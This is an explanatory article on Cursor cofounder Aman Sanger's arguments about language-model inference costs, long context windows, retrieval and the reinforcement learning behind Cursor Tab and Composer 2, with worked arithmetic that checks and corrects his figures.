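# Aman Sanger on coding models: inference costs, long context, reinforcement learning and the pace of automated programming

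## Who Aman Sanger is, and his 2023 calculation of what a language model costs to run

Aman Sanger is a software engineer and one of the four founders of Anysphere, which made Cursor, a code editor in which language models write and change much of the code. He studied computer science and mathematics at MIT. In 2022 he and Michael Truell, a friend from school and university, tried to train models for computer-aided design, the software engineers use to draw machine parts. Sanger explained why this failed in an August 2023 interview with the podcast Latent Space. They could find at most 10 billion tokens of design data (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one). Models with more than a few billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, overfitted on so little data. What models had learned from language and code also did not carry over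 to three-dimensional shapes. In December 2022 an OpenAI programme called Converge gave the pair early access to GPT-4, which could edit and debug code as well as write it. They joined two friends from MIT, Arvid Lunnemark and Sualeh Asif, who had come up with the same idea for an editor. Cursor came out in January 2023, and SpaceX has owned it since August 2026.

Sanger has argued about what models cost to run, how much text they can usefully take in, whether a coding company should train its own, and how soon they will do most programming. He has done so in short posts on X, in long interviews such as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team* of October 2024, and in one technical post on Cursor's blog, *Inference Characteristics of Llama-2*, which he signed "Aman" in the summer of 2023. He has a commercial stake in all of these questions. In the blog post he recommended an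 OpenAI model for much of the work, and disclosed in a footnote that OpenAI funded his company. He added that he had tried to be impartial and had favoured the competing model for other tasks. The post's argument is mostly arithmetic, so readers can check it themselves.

### Why reading is cheap and writing is expensive

A language model is a stack of layers, each consisting mainly of large tables of numbers called weights, or parameters. To process one token, a chip uses every weight once, for one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes about two operations per parameter. Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023 for anyone to download, has 70 billion parameters, so each token takes about 140 billion operations.

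The chip also has to fetch the weights from its memory, and at two bytes each they come to 140 GB. Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre chip in 2023, can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second and read about 2 trillion bytes a second. In the time it takes to fetch one two-byte weight, it could do 312 operations, but a single token needs only two of them. The arithmetic units therefore stay busy only if each fetched weight is used for about 156 tokens at once. Below that number the work is memory-bound, meaning the chip waits for data, and above it the work is compute-bound, so extra tokens take extra time. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), from the research group Epoch, gives the threshold as bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second), which also yields 156 for these figures.

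Prompt processing easily exceeds that threshold. The whole input exists before the model starts, so all its tokens can pass through each layer together. Generation can't work this way, because each new token depends on the one before it. With a single user, the model must fetch all 140 GB for every token it generates. Sanger told Latent Space that this makes generation around 200 times slower than prompt processing.

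Two techniques make generation more efficient. The first is the KV cache. In the step called attention, a model compares the current token with all earlier ones, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, its key and its value. The KV cache stores these lists in the chip's memory so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step. For Llama-2-70B, the cache takes 320 KB per token: 80 layers × 8 sets of keys and values × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes.

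The other technique is batching. A server handles many requests at the same time and uses each fetched weight for one token from every request. The number of requests is the batch size. A larger batch means fewer weight fetches per token, but each request still needs its own KV cache, so memory limits the batch size.

### Llama-2-70B against GPT-3.5

Sanger wanted to know whether a company should rent chips and run Llama-2-70B itself or pay OpenAI for GPT-3.5, a model of roughly similar quality. OpenAI charged $0.0015 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.002 per 1,000 generated tokens. For Llama, he assumed two A100s, the fewest that can hold the model, at $4.42 an hour for the pair, or about $0.00123 a second.

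A chip never reaches its peak speed in practice, so Sanger assumed each A100 would perform about 200 trillion operations a second, or 400 trillion for the pair. At 140 billion operations per token, the pair could process roughly 2,860 prompt tokens a second, at about $0.0004 per 1,000 tokens. GPT-3.5 cost almost four times as much.

For generation, Sanger assumed that each chip could read 1.3 trillion bytes a second from memory. The two chips then need about 54 milliseconds to read the 140 GB of weights for each token, so a single user gets fewer than 19 tokens a second, compared with about 70 from GPT-3.5. Generation at that speed costs $0.066 per 1,000 tokens, over thirty times OpenAI's price. Raising the batch size barely lengthens each step as long as memory bandwidth is the limit, so the cost per token falls almost in proportion to the batch size.

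| Cost per 1,000 tokens, 2023 | Llama-2-70B on two A100s | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $0.0004 | $0.0015 |
| Generation, batch size 1 | $0.066 | $0.002 |
| Generation, batch size 8 | $0.00825 | $0.002 |
| Generation, batch size 32 | $0.00206 | $0.002 |

Memory limits how many texts can be processed at once. The weights leave about 20 GB of the two chips' 160 GB free, and a text of 4,096 tokens needs 1.3 GB of KV cache. Sanger put the practical maximum at about 8 such texts, or 32 if each is about 1,000 tokens long. Eight A100s have 640 GB, which leaves about 500 GB for the cache, enough for roughly 370 texts of 4,096 tokens. But reading a cache that size takes more than three times as long as reading the weights, so the saving over batch size 1 is about 80-fold instead of 370-fold. Sanger mistakenly put the eight chips' memory at 1.28 TB, twice the actual amount, so he expected a batch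 of more than 512 and a 64-fold saving. The mistake hardly changes the result, and on paper the cost falls to between $0.0008 and $0.001 per 1,000 tokens, about half of OpenAI's price.

Larger batches also make users wait longer for a response. Before the model can start writing, the chips have to process every prompt in the batch, and that work is compute-bound, so doubling the batch doubles the delay. Eight A100s need almost 3 seconds to process 64 prompts of 512 tokens each (32,768 tokens in total), and about 20 seconds if each prompt has 3,596 tokens. Few people using an editor will wait 20 seconds for the first word. Sanger calculated these delays and did not measure them, since he had no access to eight A100s at the time.

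His measurements on two chips fit the theory fairly well. Llama's prompt cost was far below GPT-3.5's price at every batch size he tried. The cost of generation fell almost linearly as the batch grew, but stayed well above $0.002, especially with longer texts. On long prompts, Llama was further behind GPT-3.5 in speed than he suggested. GPT-3.5 began to answer a 3,600-token prompt after 0.4 seconds, which he described as slightly faster than Llama, but by his own formula Llama needs about 1.3 seconds on two A100s. Spreading the model over eight chips would close that gap.

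The post also gives the wrong hidden dimension (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token between layers). Sanger wrote 4,096, but he also listed 64 attention heads of 128 numbers each, which gives the correct figure of 8,192. Halving the hidden dimension would roughly halve every weight table and leave a model of about 35 billion parameters. The error doesn't affect his results, because the prompt cost uses only the parameter count, the generation cost only the size of the weights, and the KV cache only the layers, heads and head size. In *Inference Arithmetic*, Finn applies the same formula to a Llama model, counting 69.35 billion weights, and gets 142 trillion operations for 1,024 tokens, in line with Sanger's 140 billion per token.

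A bigger worry is that he compared a cost with a price. The Llama figures cover only the rent on chips that are never idle, whereas OpenAI's price could have included a profit or a subsidy. Sanger expected a startup with uneven traffic to use about half its capacity, which doubles every Llama figure. Llama's prompt cost would then be $0.0008, still well under OpenAI's $0.0015, but the comparison for generation would get worse for Llama.

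Most real requests involve both reading a prompt and generating an answer. Sanger's numbers imply that, at batch size 8, Llama is cheaper than GPT-3.5 once the prompt is about 6 times as long as the answer. If the chips are idle half the time, the prompt has to be about 22 times as long. Classification meets that threshold because the answer is a single word. So does reranking, in which a model scores passages that a cheaper search has already found and puts the most relevant first. He therefore advised using open models for prompt-heavy tasks and closed models like GPT-3.5 for generation-heavy ones. He made exceptions for overnight jobs, where delay doesn't matter, and for generation from little or no prompt, where large batches add hardly any delay.

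### Why compressing the weights helps less than it seems to

An obvious reply in 2023 was quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits. Free tools could shrink weights from 16 bits to 4, and people who ran Llama at home got text three or four times faster. Sanger told Latent Space that this gain mostly disappears in a busy data centre. Smaller weights take less time to fetch, which helps only while fetching them is the bottleneck. By the threshold formula, an A100 with 4-bit weights becomes compute-bound at about 39 tokens instead of 156. The full speed-up is available below 39 tokens, shrinks between 39 and 156, and disappears beyond 156. The smaller Llama-2 models had proportionally larger KV caches, so reading the cache could become the bottleneck even sooner, and compressing the weights doesn't shrink the cache.

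He recommended using 8 bits for everything, including the cache and the intermediate results. He expected this to halve the cost, which would roughly offset the added cost of leaving the chips half idle. Erdil's later model supports the factor of two. In it, serving Llama 3 70B in large batches costs $0.27 per million tokens with 8-bit weights and $0.51 with 16-bit weights, and the 8-bit version is slightly faster. The saving continues after the work becomes compute-bound because the H100 chips in Erdil's model do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

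### The same arithmetic inside Cursor

The language models in a code editor process much more text than they generate. Cursor Tab, for example, takes in a lot of code to predict a programmer's next edit but generates very little. Sanger said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Anysphere therefore built it on small, custom mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

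Code search is the extreme case. In a thread on X, Sanger considered reranking 500,000 tokens of code for every query, at $0.019 a query, and claimed that a 20-fold saving was possible. The starting price is about what his prompt formula gives for a model with 7 billion parameters. At 14 billion operations per token, one A100 processes 500,000 tokens in about 35 seconds, which costs about two cents. The saving comes from storing the code's KV cache and loading it for later questions instead of processing the code again. This works if the code precedes the question in the prompt, because a token's keys and values don't depend on the text after it.

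A saving of around 20-fold is plausible for a model with a compact cache. A 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and 8 sets of keys and values needs about 65 GB for 500,000 tokens. An A100 can load that cache from its host machine in about two seconds at the link's peak speed, while computing it would take 35 seconds. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has four times as many keys and values, so the saving would be closer to four-fold.

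Sanger also claimed on X to get two to three times more throughput out of GPT-4. Such a gain is possible when a customer pays for capacity by the hour instead of by the token, an arrangement OpenAI offered from early 2023. The customer can then process more tokens for the same rent by putting more load on that capacity, though each request runs slower.

Cache warming uses the same idea to reduce waiting time. Sanger explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that while the user is still typing, Cursor can guess what the request will contain, such as the file on the screen, and send that text to the model early. When the user presses Enter, most of the KV cache already exists, and the model only has to process the last few words. Cursor Tab needs this technique constantly, because without it the model would have to process thousands of tokens again after each keystroke.

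Speculative edits make clever use of the fact that a model reads code faster than it writes it. Sanger found that the best models were good at sketching a change to a file but bad at stating exactly where it went, because they miscounted lines. Simple text-matching programs failed to merge the sketch at least 40% of the time. So Anysphere trained another model to take the sketch and write out the whole file with the change included. Writing the file token by token would be very slow, and nearly all of the output would be a copy of existing code.

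The starting point for a fix was speculative decoding. In that method a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. While the large model is memory-bound, checking twenty tokens takes hardly longer than writing one. Sanger's version needs no small model, because the old file is the draft:

1. Cursor feeds the model a chunk of the original code as a guess at what it will write next.
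2. The model processes the whole chunk in parallel, as if it were a prompt, and at each position works out which token it would have written itself.
3. Every token up to the first disagreement stands. That is usually most of the chunk.
4. From the disagreement onwards the model writes the changed code one token at a time.
5. Once enough of its new tokens match the original file again, the guessing resumes from there.

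The user sees an ordinary rewrite of the file, only much faster. Fireworks, which hosted the model, reported about 1,000 tokens a second from Cursor's fine-tuned version of Llama-3-70b, roughly 13 times the speed of plain generation. That implies a plain speed of about 77 tokens a second, close to the independent estimate of 69 for Llama 3 70B from Erdil's model, so the claim looks sound. Erdil's formula for ordinary speculative decoding shows why edits gain so much more. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of acceptance, a typical figure for a small drafting model, a pass yields at most 5 tokens on average, however long the draft. At 99%, which is reasonable for code that nobody asked to change, a draft of 100 tokens yields about 63.

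### How the advice has aged

Sanger's advice about generation did not last. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) surveyed list prices from around the start of 2025 for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model the same size as Sanger's. The cheapest host charged $0.20 per million tokens and the median one about $0.70, assuming three prompt tokens for each generated token. At the same ratio, GPT-3.5 cost about $1.63 in 2023. MIRI warned that the cheapest hosts may be selling at a loss, and the most expensive charged $2.90, so these prices alone are weak evidence. But Erdil's $0.27, a cost calculated from chip rental, also suggests that the advice no longer held. By April 2026 the host DeepInfra was selling DeepSeek V3.2, an open model far stronger than GPT-3.5, at $0.26 per million prompt tokens and $0.38 per million generated.

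His arithmetic explains the change quite well. Erdil's figure assumes a batch of 136 requests, faster chips, 8-bit weights and speculative decoding, and the post had covered all of these except the faster chips. A startup with two A100s and uneven traffic couldn't fill such a batch, but a host that pools traffic from thousands of customers can, whether its model is open or closed. Most of the difference came from having enough requests, though Sanger had framed it as a choice between open and closed models. He also guessed that OpenAI processed prompts on one group of machines and generated text on another, which is now common practice. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, includes that arrangement in its baseline when it tests new hardware.

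Sanger ignored the time chips spend exchanging results, which was reasonable for two chips, but Erdil found that at scale this delay limits speed more than memory does. The delay already matters in the eight-chip setup that Sanger extrapolated to. Reading the weights there takes about 13.5 milliseconds a token, which would allow 74 tokens a second. The communication and start-up delays in Erdil's model add about 4 milliseconds, which lowers the speed to below 60 tokens a second, short of the 70 that GPT-3.5 delivered.

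Prices now reflect the difference in cost between processing a prompt and generating text more clearly than they did in 2023. OpenAI then charged only a third more for a generated token than for a prompt token, which is largely why Llama looked so cheap for prompts. On the capacity Microsoft rents out, one generated token now counts as much as eight prompt tokens for GPT-5 and four for Llama-3.3-70B, and cached prompt tokens count as nothing. Because prompts are priced closer to their cost, companies gain less by moving them to their own chips. Small open models are still used for the job Sanger recommended them for, however. The search database company turbopuffer describes a code-search agent that reranks its results with an open model of 4 billion parameters.

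Customers can now pay more to have their requests run in smaller batches. In *The Economics of LLM Inference*, mlechner describes hosts that sell the same model cheaply in large batches, at 30 to 80 tokens a second, and at a premium in small ones, at more than 100. Cursor also sells a fast mode, much like those for Claude and Codex, at six times the price for two and a half times the speed, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast.

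## Long context: from doubt in 2023 to two-million-token prompts in 2024

The simplest way to give a language model knowledge of a large program is to put the code in the prompt. The prompt has to fit within the context window, which is the largest amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can take in at once. Retrieval instead searches the code for relevant passages and puts only those in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which puts the knowledge into the model's weights.

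In November 2022 Sanger bet on models that read and write an external memory, and in August 2023 he doubted that very long prompts would work out. By March 2024 he had changed his mind, writing that prompts of about 2 million tokens might soon replace fine-tuning as the way to give a model new knowledge.

### Why he doubted long prompts in 2023

In the August 2023 interview, Latent Space asked Sanger about Magic, a startup that had announced a window of 5 million tokens. He said he was "not super bullish" on stretching attention to 100,000 or 200,000 tokens, as Anthropic was doing with its Claude models. His main objection was the price, which seemed exorbitant even at 32,000 tokens. Attention requires more computation per token as the prompt gets longer. For Llama-2-70B, attention's comparisons between tokens add less than a tenth to the work in an 8,000-token prompt, but they nearly double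 it at 100,000 tokens. When he heard that Anthropic charged the same rate for its 100,000-token window, he suspected that it wasn't using ordinary attention.

He had also heard that Claude failed to retrieve much of the text it was given. This was partly because of how it was prompted. *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, by the programmer Simon Willison, describes a December 2023 test in which Claude 2.1 had to answer a question using one sentence in a long text. Its score rose from 27% to 98% when Anthropic began the answer for it with a phrase introducing the most relevant sentence.

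Sanger expected a better approach to look more recurrent. A recurrent model keeps a state of fixed size and updates it as it reads, so generating a token takes about as much computation after a million tokens as after a thousand. He was interested in state space models, which work this way but can still process a whole text in parallel during training. However, a fixed state can't hold everything. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) reports that such models save memory but do worse on tasks that require recalling details from the text. This is a serious weakness for code, where function names must be exact.

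He called lifelong learning the most interesting unsolved question in AI. He said models learned efficiently only from their prompts, while fine-tuning needed huge numbers of examples to teach them anything new. So he already preferred prompts to fine-tuning in 2023, and he later changed his mind mostly about whether long prompts could become affordable.

### How a smaller cache makes room for long prompts

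Much of the obstacle was memory. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which compare the current token with earlier ones in different ways. In ordinary attention, every head stores its own key and value for every token in the KV cache. Sanger's example is a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 32 heads of size 128, using 16-bit (2-byte) numbers. Its cache for one token takes:

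32 layers × 32 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes, or about 0.5 MB.

In multi-query attention, all 32 heads share one set of keys and values. Each head still forms its own query, the list of numbers it compares with the stored keys. The cache shrinks 32-fold, to 16 KB per token, so a 256,000-token prompt takes as much memory as an 8,000-token prompt did before.

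By the same arithmetic, 2 million tokens take about 33 GB. That fits on a single 80 GB A100 next to the model's 14 GB of weights, whereas ordinary attention would need 14 such chips.

Multi-query attention is the most aggressive way to share keys and values among heads. Grouped-query attention gives each set of keys and values to a group of heads. Llama-2-70B uses 8 sets for 64 heads, which cuts its cache eightfold. Latent attention, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stores one compressed vector per token in each layer and expands it into separate keys and values when the model needs them. The expansion requires extra arithmetic, but Sanger's cofounder Sualeh Asif pointed out on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a memory-bound chip has spare computing capacity. Sanger added that separate keys and values for each head may carry some richness that sharing loses.

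All of these caches still grow with every token. In August 2024 Magic announced a model with a 100-million-token window. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), the company calculated that at that length, a single user's cache for the open model Llama 3.1 405B would fill 638 of Nvidia's H100 chips, even though that model already uses grouped queries. Magic said its own replacement for attention was about 1,000 times cheaper per generated token. So at 100 million tokens, Sanger's 2023 argument for a different design still looks right.

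### The cost of reading the prompt

A smaller cache does not reduce the time a model takes to process a new prompt, as Sanger said on the podcast. Prompt processing is compute-bound, and multi-query attention leaves the number of comparisons unchanged. In his example model, each token needs 14 billion operations for the weights, plus about 524,000 for every token before it. In a 256,000-token prompt, the average token has 128,000 tokens before it, which adds 67 billion operations.

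The table applies this to a single A100 at the 200 trillion operations a second that Sanger assumed in his Llama post.

| Prompt length in tokens | Cache, ordinary attention | Cache, multi-query attention | Time to read the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4.2 GB | 0.13 GB | 0.6 seconds |
| 256,000 | 134 GB | 4.2 GB | 1.7 minutes |
| 2,000,000 | 1,049 GB | 33 GB | 90 minutes |

A 256,000-token prompt therefore needs no more memory than an 8,000-token prompt used to, but takes about 160 times as long to process. People who run models at home notice the same imbalance. Willison cites measurements by Awni Hannun, who gave a 120,000-token prompt to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Mac. The computer took 350 seconds to process the prompt, then generated 31 tokens a second.

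Long prompts therefore make sense mainly when many questions can reuse the same stored cache. Google began selling context caching for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, around the time it previewed a 2-million-token window, and Anthropic offered caching by August. At the prices Willison lists, a 2-million-token prompt to Gemini cost $14. Caching cut that to $7 but added $9 an hour for storage, so it saved money from the second question in an hour. Even $7 a question is expensive for a programmer who asks dozens a day.

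Long prompts have since become cheaper. In August 2025 Anthropic charged double for prompts above 200,000 tokens on Claude Sonnet 4, and in March 2026 it dropped the surcharge across the full million-token window of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At that point OpenAI still charged extra above 272,000 tokens, and Google above 200,000. Even at a flat rate, a million tokens cost a hundred times as much as 10,000.

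### Prompts or fine-tuning

Ted Sanders of OpenAI shared Sanger's view that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach facts. Willison (2023) quotes him recommending it for specialised tasks and styles but finding it less reliable for factual recall. Sanders compared putting knowledge in the prompt to taking an exam with open notes. After caching arrived, Anthropic's Alex Albert argued, in a post quoted by Willison (2024), that developers could now include many examples in every prompt, as an alternative to fine-tuning a model, at almost no extra cost.

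The prediction that fine-tuning would lose has held up well for codebases. The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes that training models on a company's own repository has largely fizzled out because it doesn't teach them how the repository works. He isn't sure why. The training data may be too small to shift the model much, or the common method of fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to the weights, may not change the model deeply enough.

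Sanger was still interested in the idea. In October 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that VS Code, the open-source editor on which Cursor is based, was a proof of concept. Models had been trained on its code, and probably also on questions and answers about it, and they could sometimes answer questions about it quite well, though at other times they made things up. He suggested that a company could try to reproduce this for a private repository by continuing a model's general training with the repository mixed in, then having a model write questions about pieces of the code and fine-tuning on the answers. He called this an open research question.

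The question is still open. Morris (2025) argues in *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is* that a model can read documents without learning to use them, and that lasting knowledge belongs in the weights. Hazy Research has tried a middle approach that leaves the model unchanged and trains a small KV cache for a given body of text. The training takes a lot of compute, but that compute can be spread over many later questions.

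Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* names Sanger among those who have raised the idea of continual learning through very long context windows. It estimates that about 40 million tokens of text and audio might hold several months of work experience, 20 times the length Sanger had in mind. The estimate assumes that text can capture what a worker learns on the job, which is doubtful for tacit skills.

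### Retrieval as a tool for agents

In a November 2023 thread on X about what he called "Deep Context", Sanger also argued that plain retrieval encourages shallow answers. Plain retrieval cuts the code into chunks, turns each one into an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings), and gives the model the chunks whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. Suppose a programmer asks why some customers pay twice. The cause may be a retry loop in a networking file with no reference to payments, and a search for similar text will probably miss it.

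He had already described a remedy to Latent Space that August. People find their way around code by jumping to definitions, reading and searching again. He expected an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) to do much better with the same editor functions than with a single search by meaning. Coding agents now work largely this way. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that can read and edit files, run commands, and search code by exact text or by meaning.

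So Cursor kept semantic search but made it one tool among several. Turbopuffer, which stores Cursor's embeddings, reports holding more than 100 billion of them in over 10 million collections, one for each codebase. Sanger explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that computing embeddings costs more than storing them, so Cursor caches each one under a hash of its chunk of code. When a second employee opens the same company's code, the index is ready almost at once. He also thought retrieval could become much better than people believed. Husain and Clavié (2025), in *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead*, agree that the simple form of retrieval used in 2023 deserved criticism, but they argue that putting everything into every query is uneconomical even with million-token windows.

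Sanger considered training a separate open model just to find the context for a stronger model. Chroma, a search database company, later built one. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (Schmid, 2026) describes Chroma's Context-1, a 20-billion-parameter model that searches repeatedly and passes a ranked set of documents to a larger model. It works within a fixed budget, such as 32,000 tokens. When the model has nearly used up the budget, the system blocks further searches until the model discards some of what it has found.

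Sanger's 2022 bet on external memory also came true in a looser form. Agents read and write ordinary files, including notes to themselves, without special architecture. *Prosaic Continual Learning* discusses how far such notes can replace real learning. Notes can give a model the information it needs for a task, but it gets more intelligent only when its developer trains the next generation.

### How well models use what they read

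Even a cheap long prompt is useless if the model can't work with it reliably. In January 2025 Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, reported that every model he used seemed to get confused beyond 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. The models stopped following their instructions and failed to copy code correctly from the prompt, and many of his users told him the same (Willison, 2025). This evidence comes from experience with one tool rather than a controlled test, but users of a coding tool see the failures that matter here.

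Tests on other kinds of text had similar results. AI Central's *The Memory Problem* cites NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares few words with the passage that answers it. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 12 models scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. Lockwood's *Long context* quotes a Chroma study in which 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input grew.

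AbsenceBench, from June 2025, gave models an original text and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 96% on lists of numbers but only 40% on code changes from GitHub, and that 40% was the best code result among the models Willison lists. The code changes had only 10 to 200 updated lines, so the result shows a weakness with code more than with length.

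In April 2025, however, Willison gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an entire repository and a discussion of a complex change, about 203,000 tokens, and asked for an implementation. He was impressed by the result, which included a database problem he hadn't thought of. The request would have cost 63 cents at the paid rate. Models have also improved a lot since Gauthier's report. In March 2026 Latent Space's news digest reported that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can pick the right one out of several similar passages in a long conversation. Gauthier's limit of 30,000 tokens is clearly out of date, but missing one such passage in five would still cause trouble in a large program.

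Many programmers choose to stay well below the maximum. Metcalf (2025), who works on the coding agent Amp, found a window of 200,000 tokens plenty. He built one feature in a cluster of linked conversations that averaged about 80,000 tokens each. Willison also quotes a user who saw Gemini 2.5 get worse from around 100,000 tokens, as dead ends and distractions accumulated. The user regularly had the model write a summary, then started a new conversation from it.

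Cursor trained Composer 2 to do this by itself, within a window much smaller than a million tokens. The last long-text phase of its training on code went up to 256,000 tokens. When the model nears its limit, it writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. Cassano and Rush call this self-summarization in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. During reinforcement learning, the score for the finished task applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. A summary that leaves out something important tends to lead to a worse result, so the training makes such summaries less likely.

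daily.dev's summary of *Training Composer for longer horizons* gives the results of Cursor's own comparison. Self-summarization halved the errors caused by condensing the context and used a fifth of the tokens, compared with a carefully written prompt that asked for a summary. In one task, getting the game Doom to run on an unusual type of processor, an early version of Composer 2 worked for 170 turns and repeatedly cut more than 100,000 tokens down to about 1,000.

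This is close to the recurrent approach Sanger expected in 2023, with a short text as the state the model carries forward. It has the same risk of dropping a detail that later matters. But if the detail is in the code, Composer can search for it and read the file again.

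## Reinforcement learning and the decision to train Cursor's own models

In 2023 Sanger did not expect a company like his to train a model like Composer, though a year earlier he might have. In May 2022, with computer-aided design in mind, he predicted that startups would have their own models and pay specialist companies to train them, much as chip designers pay a factory. But in March 2023 he wrote that coding seemed less suited to training one's own model, and that August he told Latent Space that he had changed his mind. He had assumed that each field would need a separate model because GPT-3 was a weak generalist, but GPT-4 was good at both text and code. He thought most companies with AI products would use the "one God model" through an API, which lets one company's software call another's, and perhaps fine-tune it a little.

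Sanger thought private data could give a company an edge. In May 2023 he claimed that Google's internal code came to 86 TB, almost as much as the 92 TB in all of GitHub's public repositories, and was of much higher quality. He said a model trained on it would have a noticeable advantage. By August he called this claim "probably a little wrong". The 92 TB came from a research project's copy of GitHub, and after people pointed out mistakes he concluded that GitHub was far larger. He guessed that it held 5 to 10 trillion tokens of usable code, though he still thought Google had a meaningful fraction of that amount. Terabytes are also a poor measure of training data, since 10 trillion tokens at about four bytes each take up only 40 TB.

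In October 2024 Sanger described Cursor on the Lex Fridman Podcast as a combination of custom models and frontier models, the most capable general ones. The frontier models did the hard reasoning, while Cursor's own models did narrow jobs for which there are few examples online, such as predicting a programmer's next edit. He also said that reinforcement learning (RL) could make a small model perform as well as a bigger one, which matters for an autocomplete that runs at every keystroke. He was much less confident about improving large models. When Fridman asked how he would spend $10 trillion on it, he said he would waste a lot of the money because only the big labs knew the details of training.

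This was a smaller reversal than it looks, because Cursor still bought access to the labs' models for general intelligence and trained its own only for tasks that needed unusual speed or unusual data. The larger step came a year later with Composer, a Cursor model that does the main work of a coding agent itself.

### How reinforcement learning works on code

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that already exists. In RL, it learns from the results of its own attempts:

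1. The model tries the same task several times. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. It might be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails.
3. The training software changes the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely, and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely.
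4. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

If two of four attempts pass, the average reward is 0.5, so the passing attempts count as +0.5 and the failing ones as −0.5. If all four pass or all four fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the tasks have to be hard but not impossible.

Choosing the reward is the difficult part. Sanger said on the podcast that the training data most likely to bring massive gains was model output that a program can check. He preferred tests or formal proofs to a language model's judgement. He expected trouble with open-ended tasks, even in coding, because a perfect check for them seemed very hard to build.

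Cursor Tab, the autocomplete, partly avoids this problem because users accept or reject its suggestions all day. In the 2024 interview, Asif explained that a single guess from a model may be wrong, but at least one of ten guesses is much more likely to be right. He said Tab's training compared about 100 possible suggestions and rewarded the ones people would like more, so that the model would learn to offer those first. Sanger added that a model could usually tell which of two suggestions was better, and needed only 50 to 100 human examples to match people's preferences.

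In September 2025 three Cursor engineers, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described training Tab directly on users' choices. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, and they wanted it to show nothing when it couldn't guess the next edit. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

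0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model maximizes its reward by showing suggestions above that threshold and hiding the rest. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

To find out how to change the weights, the engineers use a result called the policy gradient theorem. The direction that raises the average reward fastest is:

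the average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken)

The average has to come from the current model's actions, so after each update Cursor must give the new version to users and collect fresh choices. This took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

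### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor released the first Composer on 29 October 2025, according to Willison (2025), and Composer 2 in March 2026. Sanger contributed to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. The team started from an open base model and compared three candidates on Cursor's own tests.

| Base model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | Error in tracking edits (lower is better) | Loss on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
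|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

The knowledge questions came from cases where earlier Composer models had to read a library's source code or search the web. In the tracking test, a model must reconstruct a file after many edits. The loss measures how badly a model predicts Cursor's private code. The team ignored the candidates' scores on agent tasks because RL changes those abilities so much.

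Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, so by Sanger's 2023 arithmetic a token takes less than half as much computation as in Llama-2-70B. Sanger (2026) explained on X that Kimi had proved the strongest on "perplexity-based evals". Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss in the last column, where DeepSeek did about 15% better than Kimi. The published figures therefore don't support his explanation, though he may have had unpublished tests in mind. Kimi scored best only on coding knowledge. The team also cited its efficiency on Cursor's infrastructure.

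The next step was continued pretraining, which is more next-token training on a large body of text, in this case mostly code. To see whether this helps RL, the team made three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of continued pretraining, then put them through the same RL run. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards.

Three versions of one small model are weak evidence, but the scores of successive Composer models support the same conclusion. Cursor scaled up RL more than 20-fold for Composer 1.5, and the score on its own benchmark, CursorBench, rose from 38.0 to 44.2. Sanger described a further fourfold increase in RL for Composer 2, which also added Kimi and continued pretraining and scored 61.3. The better starting point probably contributed at least as much to that gain as the additional RL.

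For the RL stage, Cursor built a copy of its product. Each attempt ran in a separate virtual machine, with a codebase, the tools users have and a duplicate of Cursor's servers behind them. The model never trained on the same task twice.

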